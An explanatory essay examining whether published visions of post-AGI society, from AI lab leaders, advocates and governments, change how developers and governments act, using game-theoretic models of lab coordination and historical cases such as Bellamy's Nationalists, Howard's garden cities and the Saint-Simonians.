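# Do published positive visions of post-AGI society change how developers and governments act?

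## What are published visions of post-AGI society, and who writes them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Since 2023, the heads of companies trying to build it, along with investors, campaigners and officials, have published vision documents describing the society they hope will follow. They promise cures for most diseases, expert help for everyone and, in some versions, an income that no longer depends on having a job. The documents range in length from about a page to a year-by-year chronicle with more than a dozen technical supplements.

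People disagree about what such texts are for. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a plan to prevent disasters is not enough, and that people also need a good outcome in view, "something to rally people to rise above their squabbles". *Shield your eyes*, a guide to the genre by the news outlet Axios, was less flattering, suggesting that an industry that needs hundreds of billions of dollars in new investment may have no choice "but to promise paradise". If Amodei is right, a good vision should lead rival labs or governments to do things they would not otherwise have done. Axios' explanation implies that the visions should bring in money and goodwill while their authors carry on as planned.

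### Definitions

AGI has no agreed threshold. Amodei dislikes the term and writes of "powerful AI", by which he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His predictions cover the five to ten years after such a system arrives, so a reader who uses a different threshold will also count those years from a different date.

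Superintelligence usually means AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, but its definition also varies. Fourteen researchers at Google DeepMind define it as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, according to Mentat's *DeepMind argues against the singularity*, a summary of their paper. Many human-level systems working together could meet that definition. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has written two public letters about superintelligence without giving a testable definition.

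A vision document is a published text that describes a desirable society after AGI, whether or not the author explains how to get there. It differs from a forecast, whose author tries to predict what will happen. The best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. They wrote that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal was predictive accuracy. A risk warning describes an outcome to avoid, as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares did in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A binding commitment obliges its author to do something and gives others grounds for complaint if the author does not. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, was one, although Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026.

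These categories overlap. *AI 2027* has two endings, one in human extinction and one in abundance, and Axios gave it a zero, "or maybe 4", when it scored the main AI manifestos on a five-point "utopia meter".

### The main documents

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, posted "The Intelligence Age" on his personal website on 23 September 2024. He argued that making AI systems larger would keep improving them, that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", and that "massive prosperity" would follow. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) described the post as written for engineers, investors and the general public at once. OpenAI was then reportedly closing an investment round of about $6 billion. In June 2025 Altman posted *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) on his blog, predicting that intelligence and energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s and that people will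 still love their families and swim in lakes.

Amodei's essay came out in October 2024, between Altman's two, and is about thirteen times as long as the first. He wrote it partly for people who thought he was a pessimist, and partly for specialists in biology, economics and international relations, who he hoped would write a better version. Its central prediction is that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years.

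Zuckerberg first published his vision in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a 622-word letter dated 30 July 2025. It promises everyone an AI that knows them well and helps them pursue their own goals. Windows Central's *Zuckerberg's latest AI pitch isn't about replacing you* (2025) noted that the letter appeared hours before Meta's quarterly earnings call, so investors were probably part of the intended audience. He expanded on the vision in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which is dated 10 August 2026 and is ten times as long. It restates the promise and adds a theory of safety, that many people with superintelligent assistants will keep one another in check. Two weeks earlier he had published *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026) in *The Wall Street Journal*, so this time he also wanted to reach readers in business and politics.

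OpenAI moved from essays to policy with *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), released on 6 April, which offered governments ideas for sharing the gains from superintelligence. The Decoder reported that these include a public wealth fund whose investment returns go to citizens, trials of a four-day week, and higher capital gains taxes on top earners. OpenAI then published two statements for a general audience. Altman set out five principles in *Our principles* (2026), and he and his colleague Jakub Pachocki promised "a personal AGI" to everyone on Earth in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). By August the company had a Strategic Futures team with its own blog, which Dean Ball opened with *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026). Its question is how to restructure free society to preserve individual rights and agency.

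Advocates outside the labs also write visions, and they disagree about whether to slow AI. In October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" for the technology industry and its critics. He claimed that any slowing of AI will cost lives. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, wants to delay superintelligence. In July 2026 it released *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to hold off superintelligence until 2040, which the team calls "a recommendation, not a prediction". Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of *AI 2040*, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team had moved its ideas about dividing up the galaxies out of the main text because it feared putting off policymakers in Washington.

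Governments have mostly published visions of societies that use a lot of AI, without treating AGI as a turning point. Japan's cabinet adopted "Society 5.0" in January 2016, a plan for ministries and industry in which networked data and AI support an ageing population. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, addressed to federal agencies and American industry, presented AI leadership as the way to a new golden age. China's State Council followed in August 2025 with its "AI Plus" guidelines for ministries and provinces, which aim for an "intelligent society" by 2035. None of the three describes in much detail what life would be like if machines could do most intellectual work. That may be why Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, despite its concerns about OpenAI's self-interest, judged the company's paper more visionary than anything yet from the public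 sector.

### Four points of comparison

The documents differ in how concrete they are, who is supposed to act, who shares the gains, and whether the author bears any cost.

| Document | Concreteness | Who acts | How people gain | Cost to the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, "The Intelligence Age" | Low | Builders of AI, chips and power | Cheap AI | None stated |
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | High on outcomes | Markets, for most benefits | Health, growth in poor countries | None stated |
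| Meta, *Personal Superintelligence* | Low | Meta and its users | A personal assistant | None stated |
| OpenAI, *Industrial policy* | Named policies | Governments | A stake in a fund | Grants; taxes if enacted |
| Meta, *The Future is for Everyone* | Products and policies, few figures | Labs, users, US government | Free or cheap AI | Some control over releases |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040* | High on the route | US and Chinese governments | A cash dividend | Mainly staff time |

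A long vision can still be vague. The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) counted 6,542 words and eleven numbers in Zuckerberg's second letter. The only sum of money is a $50,000 bonus for teachers in one Louisiana parish, and he gives no amount for the fund he announces for communities near Meta's data centres. Altman justified being vague in 2024 by writing that the future would be so bright that "no one can do it justice". Amodei instead included many details, expecting to get some wrong, because he thought a concrete vision would advance discussion more than a hedged one.

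He does describe the future society concretely, however, and sets aside when powerful AI will arrive. *AI 2040* is unusual because it is just as specific about how to get there. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, then trace the existing ones (the team thinks it could find 98.5% of them), and then move them all into data centres that each side can inspect. In the mid-2030s they would stop at systems on a par with the best human minds and spend years using those systems to work out how to make anything stronger safe. This detail doesn't prove the plan is accurate, but it lets readers check it. One reader soon found a footnote in which world output grew by "200x orders of magnitude". Most of the labs' visions say little about the steps involved, which would be more useful to anyone deciding what to do next than a detailed picture of the result.

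The few steps these visions propose tend to be ones the lab itself would take. In 2025 Altman outlined two, both of which OpenAI was already working on. The first was to solve the alignment problem, which means making sure that AI systems reliably pursue what people want, and the second was to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Zuckerberg asks more of others. He wants other labs to give the government unfinished versions of their models so that officials can prepare, and in return he wants the government not to delay releases. OpenAI's policy paper leaves the main steps to legislators, and *AI 2040* leaves them to two rival states.

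*AI 2040* describes a future in which, around 2040, AI systems that have proved trustworthy take the final say over dangerous powers such as nuclear weapons, while elected leaders keep control of ordinary policy. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects that even hopeful visions of this type leave people little say in their own future.

Nearly all the writers promise that everyone will share in the gains, but they mean different things by it. Zuckerberg means access to the product, with free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power. In 2025 he spoke dismissively of a humanity living "on a dole" of AI's output. A public wealth fund would instead give citizens part-ownership. In *AI 2040*, citizens receive a dividend that starts at $25,000 a person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million two years later, and other countries receive a share of the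 wealth for keeping to the agreement. Access seems the easiest of these for an AI company to promise, since a company that sells AI already wants as many users as it can get.

The texts are weakest on costly actions, meaning steps that lose the author money, speed or power and so are evidence of more than talk. OpenAI attached research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models to its text, which is not much for a company that investors already valued at roughly $150 billion in 2024. The taxes it proposes could cost its investors far more, but only if a legislature passes them. Similarly, the international body that Altman and Pachocki want could slow frontier development, but only if it is created.

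Zuckerberg's second letter contains the clearest sacrifice of power. He wrote that Meta is giving its independent directors authority to approve the safety criteria for new models and to check each release against them. But he also conceded that Meta is "a founder-controlled company", so he can replace the directors who would be checking him. The advocates don't have much to lose either. The AI Futures Project put most of a year's work into its scenario, but AI companies would bear the cost of the slowdown. Andreessen's firm stands to profit from the faster AI development he demands.

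### Three possible effects

A vision could change conduct through a coordination effect, in which several actors behave differently because each now expects the others to. It could have a recruitment effect, changing who joins, stays at or leaves an organisation or movement. It could also provide legitimation, making an actor or a course already chosen seem acceptable to the public, regulators, investors or staff. Critics tend to suspect legitimation. Salvaggio (2026), for example, called OpenAI's policy paper a "policymercial" two days after its release.

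One document can have all three effects. In his letter of August 2026, Zuckerberg urges the other labs to give their boards similar powers over releases, which would lead to coordination if each lab came to expect the others to comply. He also says he is surprised that so many people developing AI talk of doom, and a researcher tired of such talk might see this as a reason to work at Meta. The passages on teachers' bonuses and electricity prices could soften opposition to data centres that Meta intends to build anyway. We can't tell which of these effects occurred from the letter's wording or its author's sincerity, because even a self-serving letter might change what rivals expect of one another, and a sincere one might only improve its author's reputation.

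## How could a document change what a developer or a government does?

A document affects what people do only through those who read it or hear about it. It might change what they expect others to do, what they stand to gain or lose by a choice, or who makes that choice. The distinction matters because rival labs can fail to slow down for different reasons. Two labs may both be willing to hold back while each doubts that the other will. Or each may prefer to race whatever the other does, in which case an essay about a shared future will not get them to stop by reassuring them about each other.

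### Focal points

People who want to make matching choices but can't talk beforehand often succeed by picking the option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Schelling gives the example of a couple who lose each other in a department store. If the management has put up a conspicuous sign suggesting that separated customers meet at the information booth, both will go there, even if another spot would have suited them better.

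Focal points can help people coordinate even when they want different things. Schelling asked people to choose heads or tails without talking to their partners. If both chose heads, player A got $3 and player B got $2. If both chose tails, the prizes were reversed, and if their choices differed, neither got anything. Heads was chosen by 16 of the 22 people in A's position and 15 of the 22 in B's, so most of the Bs settled for the smaller prize. In another problem, one person had lost $16 and another had found it. They could keep the money only if the amounts they separately wrote down added up to no more than $16. A mediator had suggested $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder, and all 15 respondents wrote down that split.

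A vision document could work as a mediator does, by making a specific suggestion that rivals can converge on. Schelling thought that fact-finding reports sometimes settle disputes this way, and he attributed their influence more to the suggestion than to the facts. Most of the labs' visions offer little of this kind, because goals like "massive prosperity" don't specify what another lab should do. Zuckerberg's proposal that boards approve the safety criteria for new models is specific enough that another lab could copy it, and outsiders could see whether it had.

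Too much information can also spoil a focal point. Schelling gave people incomes of $100 and $150 and asked them to share a $25 tax bill, and most divided it in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most split the bill equally instead. A lab leader who has read half a dozen manifestos with different proposals may have similar trouble finding a focal point, with no default like the equal split to fall back on.

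Rivals also have a reason to resist a lab's plan. Schelling noticed that an obvious place to settle often gives one side bargaining power, as heads did for player A, so a lab gains an advantage if its own plan is accepted as the natural compromise. In an experiment summarised by the American Economic Association, pairs of players competed for disks of different value. Many matches turned into games of chicken, with both players claiming the best disk until just before time ran out. In one lopsided layout, though, the player favoured by the focal point earned 10% more on average across 72 matches.

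### Common knowledge

The sign in the department store helps only if each partner expects the other to have seen it. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) imagines two co-workers who get separated on a crowded bus. An acquaintance on the pavement shouts an invitation to get off for a drink. Each wants to go only if the other goes. If one of them isn't sure that the other heard, he stays on the bus. He also stays if he knows that she heard but doubts that she knows he did. They need common knowledge of the invitation, which means that both know about it, both know that both know, and so on without end.

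Chwe uses this idea to explain why advertisers pay extra for very popular programmes when selling products that people want only if others do too. Viewers learn about the product and that millions of others have just heard of it. An essay that everyone in the industry discusses could have the same advantage over a private conversation between two chief executives, particularly if more than two labs have to act.

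In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and two colleagues tested whether people's willingness to cooperate depends on what they know about each other's knowledge. They paired online players as a butcher and a baker, who could each work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work together for a larger one, which they got only if both chose it. According to Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), about 15% of people tried to cooperate when they knew the payoffs but not whether their partner did. About 50% did so when they also knew that their partner knew, and 85% when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both. Pacific Standard put the sample at 1,033 people across four experiments.

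Nobody can track an endless series of beliefs about beliefs, and people seem to use whether an event was public as a shortcut. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, gave participants stories in which two characters learned of an event such as a car crash. When the characters had watched the event together, participants were on average 88% certain that the characters knew about it, and 73% certain about beliefs nested six deep. Participants were much less certain about the deeper beliefs when one character had learned of the event separately, without the other's knowledge.

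These results support the claim that publicity helps people coordinate, but the players in the laboratory heard the real payoffs over a loudspeaker and had no reason to doubt them. A chief executive's essay gives only his opinion of the payoffs, and rivals may suspect his motives. Chwe also points out that people need shared symbols to know how others will understand a message. For example, two labs could read Altman's advice to solve alignment before making superintelligence cheap and disagree about whether "solve" means waiting.

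### A model with two labs

Suppose two labs must each decide whether to restrain their work on more powerful AI or to race, without knowing what the other will choose. If both restrain, each gets a payoff of 4. A lab that restrains alone gets 0. A lab that races gets 3 whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone.

Let p be the probability one lab assigns to the other restraining itself. The expected payoff from restraint is 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p), or 4p, and the payoff from racing is 3, so restraint is better only if p is greater than 3/4.

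Suppose the lab starts with p at 0.5 and its managers then read a document that raises their estimate to 0.6. The expected payoff from restraint rises from 2 to 2.4, which is still less than the 3 from racing, so the lab keeps racing. If the document had raised p to 0.8, the payoff from restraint would have been 3.2 and the lab would have changed course. An observer who looked only at conduct would conclude that the document that raised p to 0.6 had no effect, although it changed the managers' estimate. The observer could also give too much credit to a document that appeared when p was already 0.74, because a very small increase would then be enough to change the lab's conduct.

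The threshold for confidence in each rival rises with the number of rivals. If a lab needs two rivals to hold back, and thinks each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance that both will is 64%. With four rivals, the lab would have to be about 93% sure of each one. Caution can raise the threshold further. *Which Expectations to Follow*, a study of stag hunts, notes that people who dislike risk may choose the option that avoids the worst outcome over the one with the highest expected payoff.

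The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma if one payoff changes, so that a lab that races while the other restrains gets 5, because it captures the market or gains a lasting military advantage for its government. If both race, each still gets 3. The expected payoff from racing is then 5p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 2p, which is larger than the expected payoff from restraint, 4p, for every possible value of p.

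| Chance that the other lab restrains | Payoff from restraint | Payoff from racing, stag hunt | Payoff from racing, prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will hold back. It also has a motive to mislead, because a racing lab's payoff rises by 2 if it tricks its rival into holding back, and a warm public statement about shared caution would be an easy way to do that. In the stag hunt, a racing lab gets 3 whatever its rival does, so it gains nothing by tricking its rival into holding back.

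Someone has to change the payoffs to end the dilemma. If a lab that races loses 2 through fines, cancelled contracts or resignations, its expected payoff falls to 1 + 2p. Restraint then becomes the better choice once p exceeds 1/2, so the lab's decision again depends on its beliefs. The inspections and joint control of chips in *AI 2040* would make such penalties easier to apply, but the document can only propose these measures.

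Repetition can have a similar effect if the labs face the same choice many times, each can see what the other did, and both will race permanently once either defects. A lab that defects gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round, so it will keep restraining itself if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. This works only if there are later rounds, and a lab that expects the first superintelligence to settle the contest permanently won't worry much about retaliation.

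Nobody knows which of these games the labs are in. Their leaders have to guess at the payoffs, and may base some of those guesses on vision documents. A text that dwells on what the first owner of a "country of geniuses" could do may raise the apparent reward for racing alone from 3 to 5. So a document could inspire its readers and still make restraint harder, even if its author wants everyone to cooperate.

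### Expectations that help to fulfil themselves

Some predictions come true partly because people act on them. Chip roadmaps work this way, because suppliers that expect the rest of the industry to reach a published target have a reason to be ready for it. Sociologists who study such expectations argue that they matter most before a technology is proven. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes promises as crucial to the momentum of ventures that need continued investment before anyone can show that the product is useful.

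*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) brought this research together. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) summarises its argument as a loop in which a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make it more likely to come true. The loop can begin with a few believers. Others take their spending as evidence that the promise will come true and join, partly because they don't want to be left behind, and the new spending looks like stronger evidence.

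The loop often fails. Money and talent can't make an impossible technology work, and the Expectations Network, a group of researchers founded in 2002 to study these dynamics, observes that early hype about a new field often far exceeds what follows.

Even when the loop succeeds, it may bring about only part of the vision. Someone who invests in a data centre has to believe that AI will be profitable, but not that the profits will be widely shared. Altman's claim in 2024 that larger systems would keep getting better could therefore help make itself true by attracting money to build them. That money does much less to bring about the "massive prosperity" he predicted for everyone, which also depends on taxes, wages and politics. A rival lab might even speed up if it read the same essay as a sign that OpenAI is close to its goal.

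A broader idea from the same field, the sociotechnical imaginary, describes what a whole society comes to regard as a good future. Jasanoff defined these imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people hope to reach through science and technology. She and Kim introduced the concept in 2009 and applied it to nations. Their 2015 book, *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, collects case studies ranging from Austrian nuclear power to Korean stem cell research. *Shaping the future*, a review of 306 papers by Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, explains that the 2015 version of the concept also covers companies, professional bodies and social movements.

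On this definition, a chief executive's essay becomes an imaginary only once other people adopt its vision and institutions repeat it and build on it. Officials may then stop treating the arrival of AGI as a choice and start planning around it as a fact. Barkett applies the concept to Altman's and Amodei's 2024 essays, but acknowledges that close reading can't establish how audiences received them. Such diffuse influence is hard to demonstrate because its main sign would be alternatives that nobody raised.

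### Staff, agendas and reputations

A vision can also change an organisation by affecting who works there, even if it changes nobody's mind. If people who share a lab's stated mission accept its job offers more often than others do, and people who come to dislike the mission leave, the staff will drift towards the published vision. These employees might make different choices in their daily work, or threaten to resign if managers abandon the mission. Losing them would harm a lab that can't easily replace them. But researchers also choose employers for pay, colleagues and computing power. When an essay leads a researcher to switch labs, their work moves to the new lab, but the way AGI is built may not change.

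For governments, timing may matter more than persuasion. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that problems, proposed solutions and political moods develop largely separately. Occasionally a crisis or a new administration brings them together and opens a "policy window", usually a short one, in which advocates who have a proposal ready can attach it to the problem of the moment. A document could therefore go unused for years before it matters, and even an excellent one might never be used. An official with two weeks to respond to mass layoffs could use a detailed plan for a public wealth fund, but would get little help from a general assurance like Altman's that people will still swim in lakes. Even a proposal that gets considered may fail, because legislators reject many of the ideas they discuss.

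Legitimation influences the people whose consent or tolerance an organisation needs. Suchman (1995), in *Managing Legitimacy*, distinguished three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, and Zuckerberg's passage on bonuses for teachers near a Meta data centre plainly appeals to that. Moral legitimacy rests on approval, which a company might win by promising to cure diseases. An organisation has cognitive legitimacy when people find it easy to understand or take it for granted, as they might if they saw AGI companies as the natural next stage of industry.

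A published vision can change what governments do by winning legitimacy for a company. A local council might permit a data centre it would otherwise have refused, or a regulator might leave the company alone, while the company carries on as it intended. *Legitimacy in the Literature* (Stephens, 2025) distinguishes being seen to meet people's expectations from actually meeting them. A well-written letter can be enough to make a company appear to meet them.

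A published vision can also create trouble for its author later. Critics, employees and legislators can quote a public promise back at the company that made it, and each of them knows that the others have seen it too. Like the penalty in the two-lab model, the embarrassment discourages the company from breaking ranks. This works only if the promise is specific enough to break and someone whose goodwill the company needs cares about it. Meta would plainly contradict Zuckerberg's letter of August 2026 if it released a model without its directors' approval, but it is hard to think of anything OpenAI could do that would plainly contradict "The Intelligence Age". Authors can foresee being held to specific promises, which gives them a reason to stay vague.

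### Five tests of influence

All these mechanisms are plausible, so it is easy to tell a story in which almost any document influenced almost any later decision. Five tests make such stories harder to sustain:

1. Timing: the action came after publication.
2. Match: the action resembles something distinctive in the document, and not just an idea already in circulation.
3. Route: records or witnesses connect the text to the decision.
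4. Cost: the action lost the actor money, speed or power.
5. Comparison: similar actors who ignored the document behaved differently.

If an American state set up a public wealth fund for AI a year after OpenAI's policy paper, the timing would be consistent with the paper having influenced it. A fund that merely paid residents a dividend would be weak evidence of influence, because Alaska has done that with oil money since 1982. The evidence would be stronger if legislators had copied an unusual rule from the paper. A committee memo that discussed the paper would show how it could have influenced them, and the state would bear a cost if it gave up other spending to finance the fund. We could compare the state with others that had similar budgets and politics but whose legislators had paid the paper no attention.

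Private lobbying can make a document pass the tests of timing and match even when it had no influence. A company's lobbyists might ask for a programme in the spring and get an official's agreement. The company then publishes a vision that includes the programme in the summer, and the government announces it in the autumn. The announcement follows the document and closely resembles it, but the government would have done the same if the company had published nothing. The best protection is evidence of a route from the document itself, not just from the company, to the decision. Even a citation can mislead, since officials like to quote respectable sources for decisions they have already made. A draft that officials changed after reading the document would be more convincing.

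Commercial incentives make it similarly hard to tell whether a document influenced the company that published it. A company that plans to give away an AI assistant to attract users might first publish an essay about AI for everyone. The launch would then match the essay because both came from the same business plan. Companies also choose when to publish. Zuckerberg's 2025 letter and "The Intelligence Age" both came out when investors were already paying attention, so a large investment soon afterwards would be weak evidence that either text had influenced anyone. Barkett accepts that talk of inevitability can support a company's valuation and that humanitarian language can reduce its regulatory risk, although he thinks these motives are only part of the explanation.

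The cost test helps rule out commercial motives because profit doesn't easily explain a step that loses money. But some apparent sacrifices are investments. A lab that delays a model might be protecting its reputation with business customers, and might have delayed it without any published vision. The test is less useful for ruling out lobbying, since governments often spend heavily on things that lobbyists want.

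Comparing labs is the most informative test in principle and the hardest to run. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and they differ in many ways. Their leaders also read one another's essays, so there may be no lab that ignored a prominent document. If the document did help labs coordinate, the other labs would have changed their behaviour too, and comparing them with the author's lab would understate the effect. It can be better to compare a lab with its own earlier plans, if someone recorded them before the document appeared.

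If an action passes only on timing and match, a lobbyist or a business plan could explain it just as well as the document could. A recorded route from the document to the action is much stronger evidence of influence, especially if the actor gave something up to act or comparable actors did something else. These standards will miss some real influence, including influence on readers in the two-lab model who moved from 0.5 to 0.6 but kept racing, and on officials who dropped an idea without ever writing it down.

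## Did utopian books and communities get their societies built?

The labs' visions are at most a few years old, so it is too early to see all their effects, but those of nineteenth-century utopian writers have had much longer. These writers also expected new machinery to bring plenty for everyone, and some of their followers spent years or most of their money on the cause. None of the writers got the whole society they described, but a few left behind towns, banks or laws.

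### Bellamy's readers

Edward Bellamy published the novel *Looking Backward* in 1888. Its narrator falls asleep in 1887 and wakes in 2000 to find that the nation owns all industry. Everyone serves in an "industrial army" until the age of 45 and receives an equal share of what the country produces. According to Marxists Internet Archive's *Ralph Nader and the Legacy of Revolt*, the book sold 10,000 copies in its first year, 200,000 in its second, and more than a million in the United States and England by the early 1890s.

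Some readers of Bellamy's novel organised to promote his ideas. In the summer of 1888 a Boston reporter, Cyrus Willard, asked Bellamy to endorse an association for this purpose, and 25 people came to the first regular meeting of the Boston Nationalist Club that December. (The name referred to nationalising industry.) By 1891 there were about 165 clubs nationwide, but they reached only a small part of the novel's audience. Their magazine never had more than 9,000 paying subscribers, fewer than one for every hundred copies of the novel sold.

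The clubs started as ethical societies and at first banned political action. Then a new farmers' party, the People's Party or Populists, began to demand public ownership of the railways and telegraph. Bellamy supported the party in print and ran for presidential elector on its 1892 ticket. But Edward Bellamy House's *Talking Politics* (2022) notes that he feared the Nationalists would turn into mere "campaign clubs". Hundreds of club members left for the party, which had some prospect of winning elections soon. Bellamy's newspaper closed in February 1894, and by 1896 only a few isolated groups remained.

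The timing fits the novel having influenced the Populists, and there is good evidence of how it could have done so. McHugh's *Midwestern Populist Leadership and Edward Bellamy* reports that farm newspapers offered the book to new subscribers and that two editors of Nebraska's leading Populist paper belonged to Nationalist clubs. Lorenzo Lewelling, the Populist governor of Kansas, said "I am a nationalist myself." The historian Sidney Fine credited the Nationalists with helping to get public ownership of railways into the party's programme.

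But McHugh doesn't claim to establish causation, and her explanation for the novel's appeal suggests that many Populists would have made similar demands without it. They already believed that railway owners and bankers were living off other people's work. Bellamy gave them a picture of the future to go with their grievances. The party also never adopted his most distinctive proposal, equal incomes for all. Some of the strongest claims about the book's influence came from people with reasons to exaggerate. Opponents blamed "Bellamyism" for the Populist government in Kansas because they thought the label would hurt it, and several old Populists praised the book's influence at a memorial event for its author.

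The novel may have had more effect on cities. Places Journal's *The Splendor of Our Public and Common Life* links the clubs to the local politicians who brought trams, electricity and other services under public control in the following decades. Emil Seidel, who became mayor of Milwaukee in 1910, wrote that *Looking Backward* had "tossed me headlong into the cause of Socialism". Sylvester Baxter, a founder of the first club, became secretary of Boston's metropolitan park commission in 1892.

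These records trace how a book reached people with power, which sales figures can't do. It is harder to show that events would have gone differently without the book. Baxter himself told an audience in 1891 that public waterworks, parks and libraries showed which way the age was already moving. If he was right, American cities would probably have taken over some of these services even if Bellamy had never written his novel.

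### Howard's garden cities

The English social reformer Ebenezer Howard read Bellamy's *Looking Backward* and helped to get it published in England. But O'Sullivan explains in *Letchworth* that Howard rejected Bellamy's central direction of the economy and preferred the anarchist Peter Kropotkin's idea of self-sufficient towns whose residents cooperate voluntarily. In *To-morrow: A Peaceful Path to Real Reform* (1898), Howard proposed "garden cities", towns of limited size with their own industry and a surrounding belt of farmland.

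Howard cared as much about how to pay for garden cities as about their layout. Trustees would hold the land for the residents and raise rents as people and businesses moved in and the land became more valuable. They would use the rent to repay the town's lenders and fund local welfare, so the gains would go to the community instead of private landlords. In a 1919 lecture that Stanley found in the archives (*Not a Garden City*, 2019), Howard called community ownership of the land the "first essential element" of a garden city.

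Ebenezer Howard's supporters formed the Garden City Association in 1899 and began building Letchworth, north of London, in 1903. By then a barrister and a surveyor had taken over much of the leadership. They doubted that anyone would invest in a town run by an elected council of residents, so they set up a company that limited dividends to 5%. Investors were still wary, and by the formal opening the company had raised only £40,000 of its £300,000 nominal capital. For more than ten years the town could not afford to build houses, shops or public buildings itself.

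Residents also had reasons to resist Howard's scheme. According to O'Sullivan, the company offered them a choice between 99-year leases and ten-year leases, which would have let the town raise rents for the communal fund as land values grew. Almost all chose 99 years to lock in the lower rent, even though they might have welcomed the fund in principle.

The company's directors, not the residents, controlled the town. The limit on dividends ended in 1949, and a 1967 law allowed residents to buy the land under their homes. Part of the idea survives in a local charitable foundation, which owns property in Letchworth and spends about £4 million of its income a year on social and cultural projects. The foundation resembles, on a small scale, the public wealth fund in OpenAI's policy paper.

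After the First World War, Howard and his allies lobbied for a hundred new towns. Country Life recounts that the government mostly added suburbs to existing towns instead, and Howard again raised private money to start a second garden city, Welwyn. Memorial University's *Garden Cities* notes that his movement, on principle, neither sought nor accepted government finance for either town. Meanwhile, councils adopted garden-city housing densities for their own estates, which they could do without giving residents any control of the land.

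The state took up new towns after the Second World War. In 1945, a committee under Lord Reith accepted the possibility of building them. UK Parliament's *New towns* records that the committee included leading figures from Howard's old association. The New Towns Act of 1946 let the government designate land for entire towns, and 27 were built after the war, according to Country Life.

This is much better evidence of influence than Bellamy's sales. The Act came 48 years after the book, but the association connects the two without a break. The government also committed public money and land. The New Towns matched Howard's planned layout well, but they were a poor match for what he called essential. Stanley shows that the government owned the towns and that members of the government opposed letting them run themselves.

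The movement made similar requests of the government in 1919 and 1946, each time just after a war, when the country needed homes. By 1946, however, a Labour government was in power, many of its members had read Bellamy, and officials could visit two working garden cities. The book alone had not been enough in 1919. Its supporters probably shaped the form of the rebuilding once a government wanted to plan new towns, which is the kind of policy window Kingdon described.

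### The Saint-Simonians

Henri de Saint-Simon, a French count who died in 1825, wanted scientists, engineers and industrialists to run society and improve the lives of the poor. Prosper Enfantin and other followers built a partly religious movement from his ideas. Eckalbar (1979) notes that they looked forward to a worldwide economic association managed by an enormous bank. To reach people who could build things, they lectured to students at the École polytechnique, France's elite engineering school, and sent their newspaper free to engineers. The movement lost its unity in 1832, when Enfantin and two colleagues went on trial.

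Former members of the Saint-Simonian movement later did well in railways and banking. The brothers Emile and Isaac Pereire had joined the movement after meeting Saint-Simon in Paris. They introduced France's first passenger railway in 1837, according to Davies's *Emile and Isaac Pereire*. By 1848 Enfantin was an administrator of the Paris–Lyon railway, and other former members were engineers or promoters of competing lines. In 1852 the Pereires founded the Crédit Mobilier, a bank that used middle-class investors' savings to finance railways and other large projects. Davies stresses how much they depended on Napoleon III, who had seized power in 1851. The bank failed in 1867, and many small shareholders lost their savings.

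The Suez Canal shows that a project can go ahead without the people who promoted it. Enfantin travelled to Egypt in 1833 but couldn't interest its ruler, and plague killed some of his followers there. In 1846 he founded a society to study the route. An engineer on Napoleon's expedition had calculated that the Mediterranean and the Red Sea differed in level by about nine metres. The society's surveyors found that they were almost level, which removed a serious technical objection. But Ferdinand de Lesseps, a former French consul who had discussed the idea with Enfantin in the 1830s, won the backing of a new Egyptian ruler after 1854 and built the canal without Enfantin's society.

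The Saint-Simonians are the best historical example of a recruitment effect. Their doctrine brought ambitious engineers and financiers together, and they kept working on similar projects for decades after the organisation collapsed. The movement had also wanted a giant bank to direct industry, and the Crédit Mobilier is a fairly distinctive match for that idea.

The cost test is a problem because the railways and the bank made the Pereires rich. The comparison test is also a problem, because Britain had passenger railways before France, without help from Saint-Simonians, and the banker James de Rothschild backed French lines for ordinary commercial reasons. The movement may have changed how quickly France built its railways and how it paid for them, but France would surely have built them anyway.

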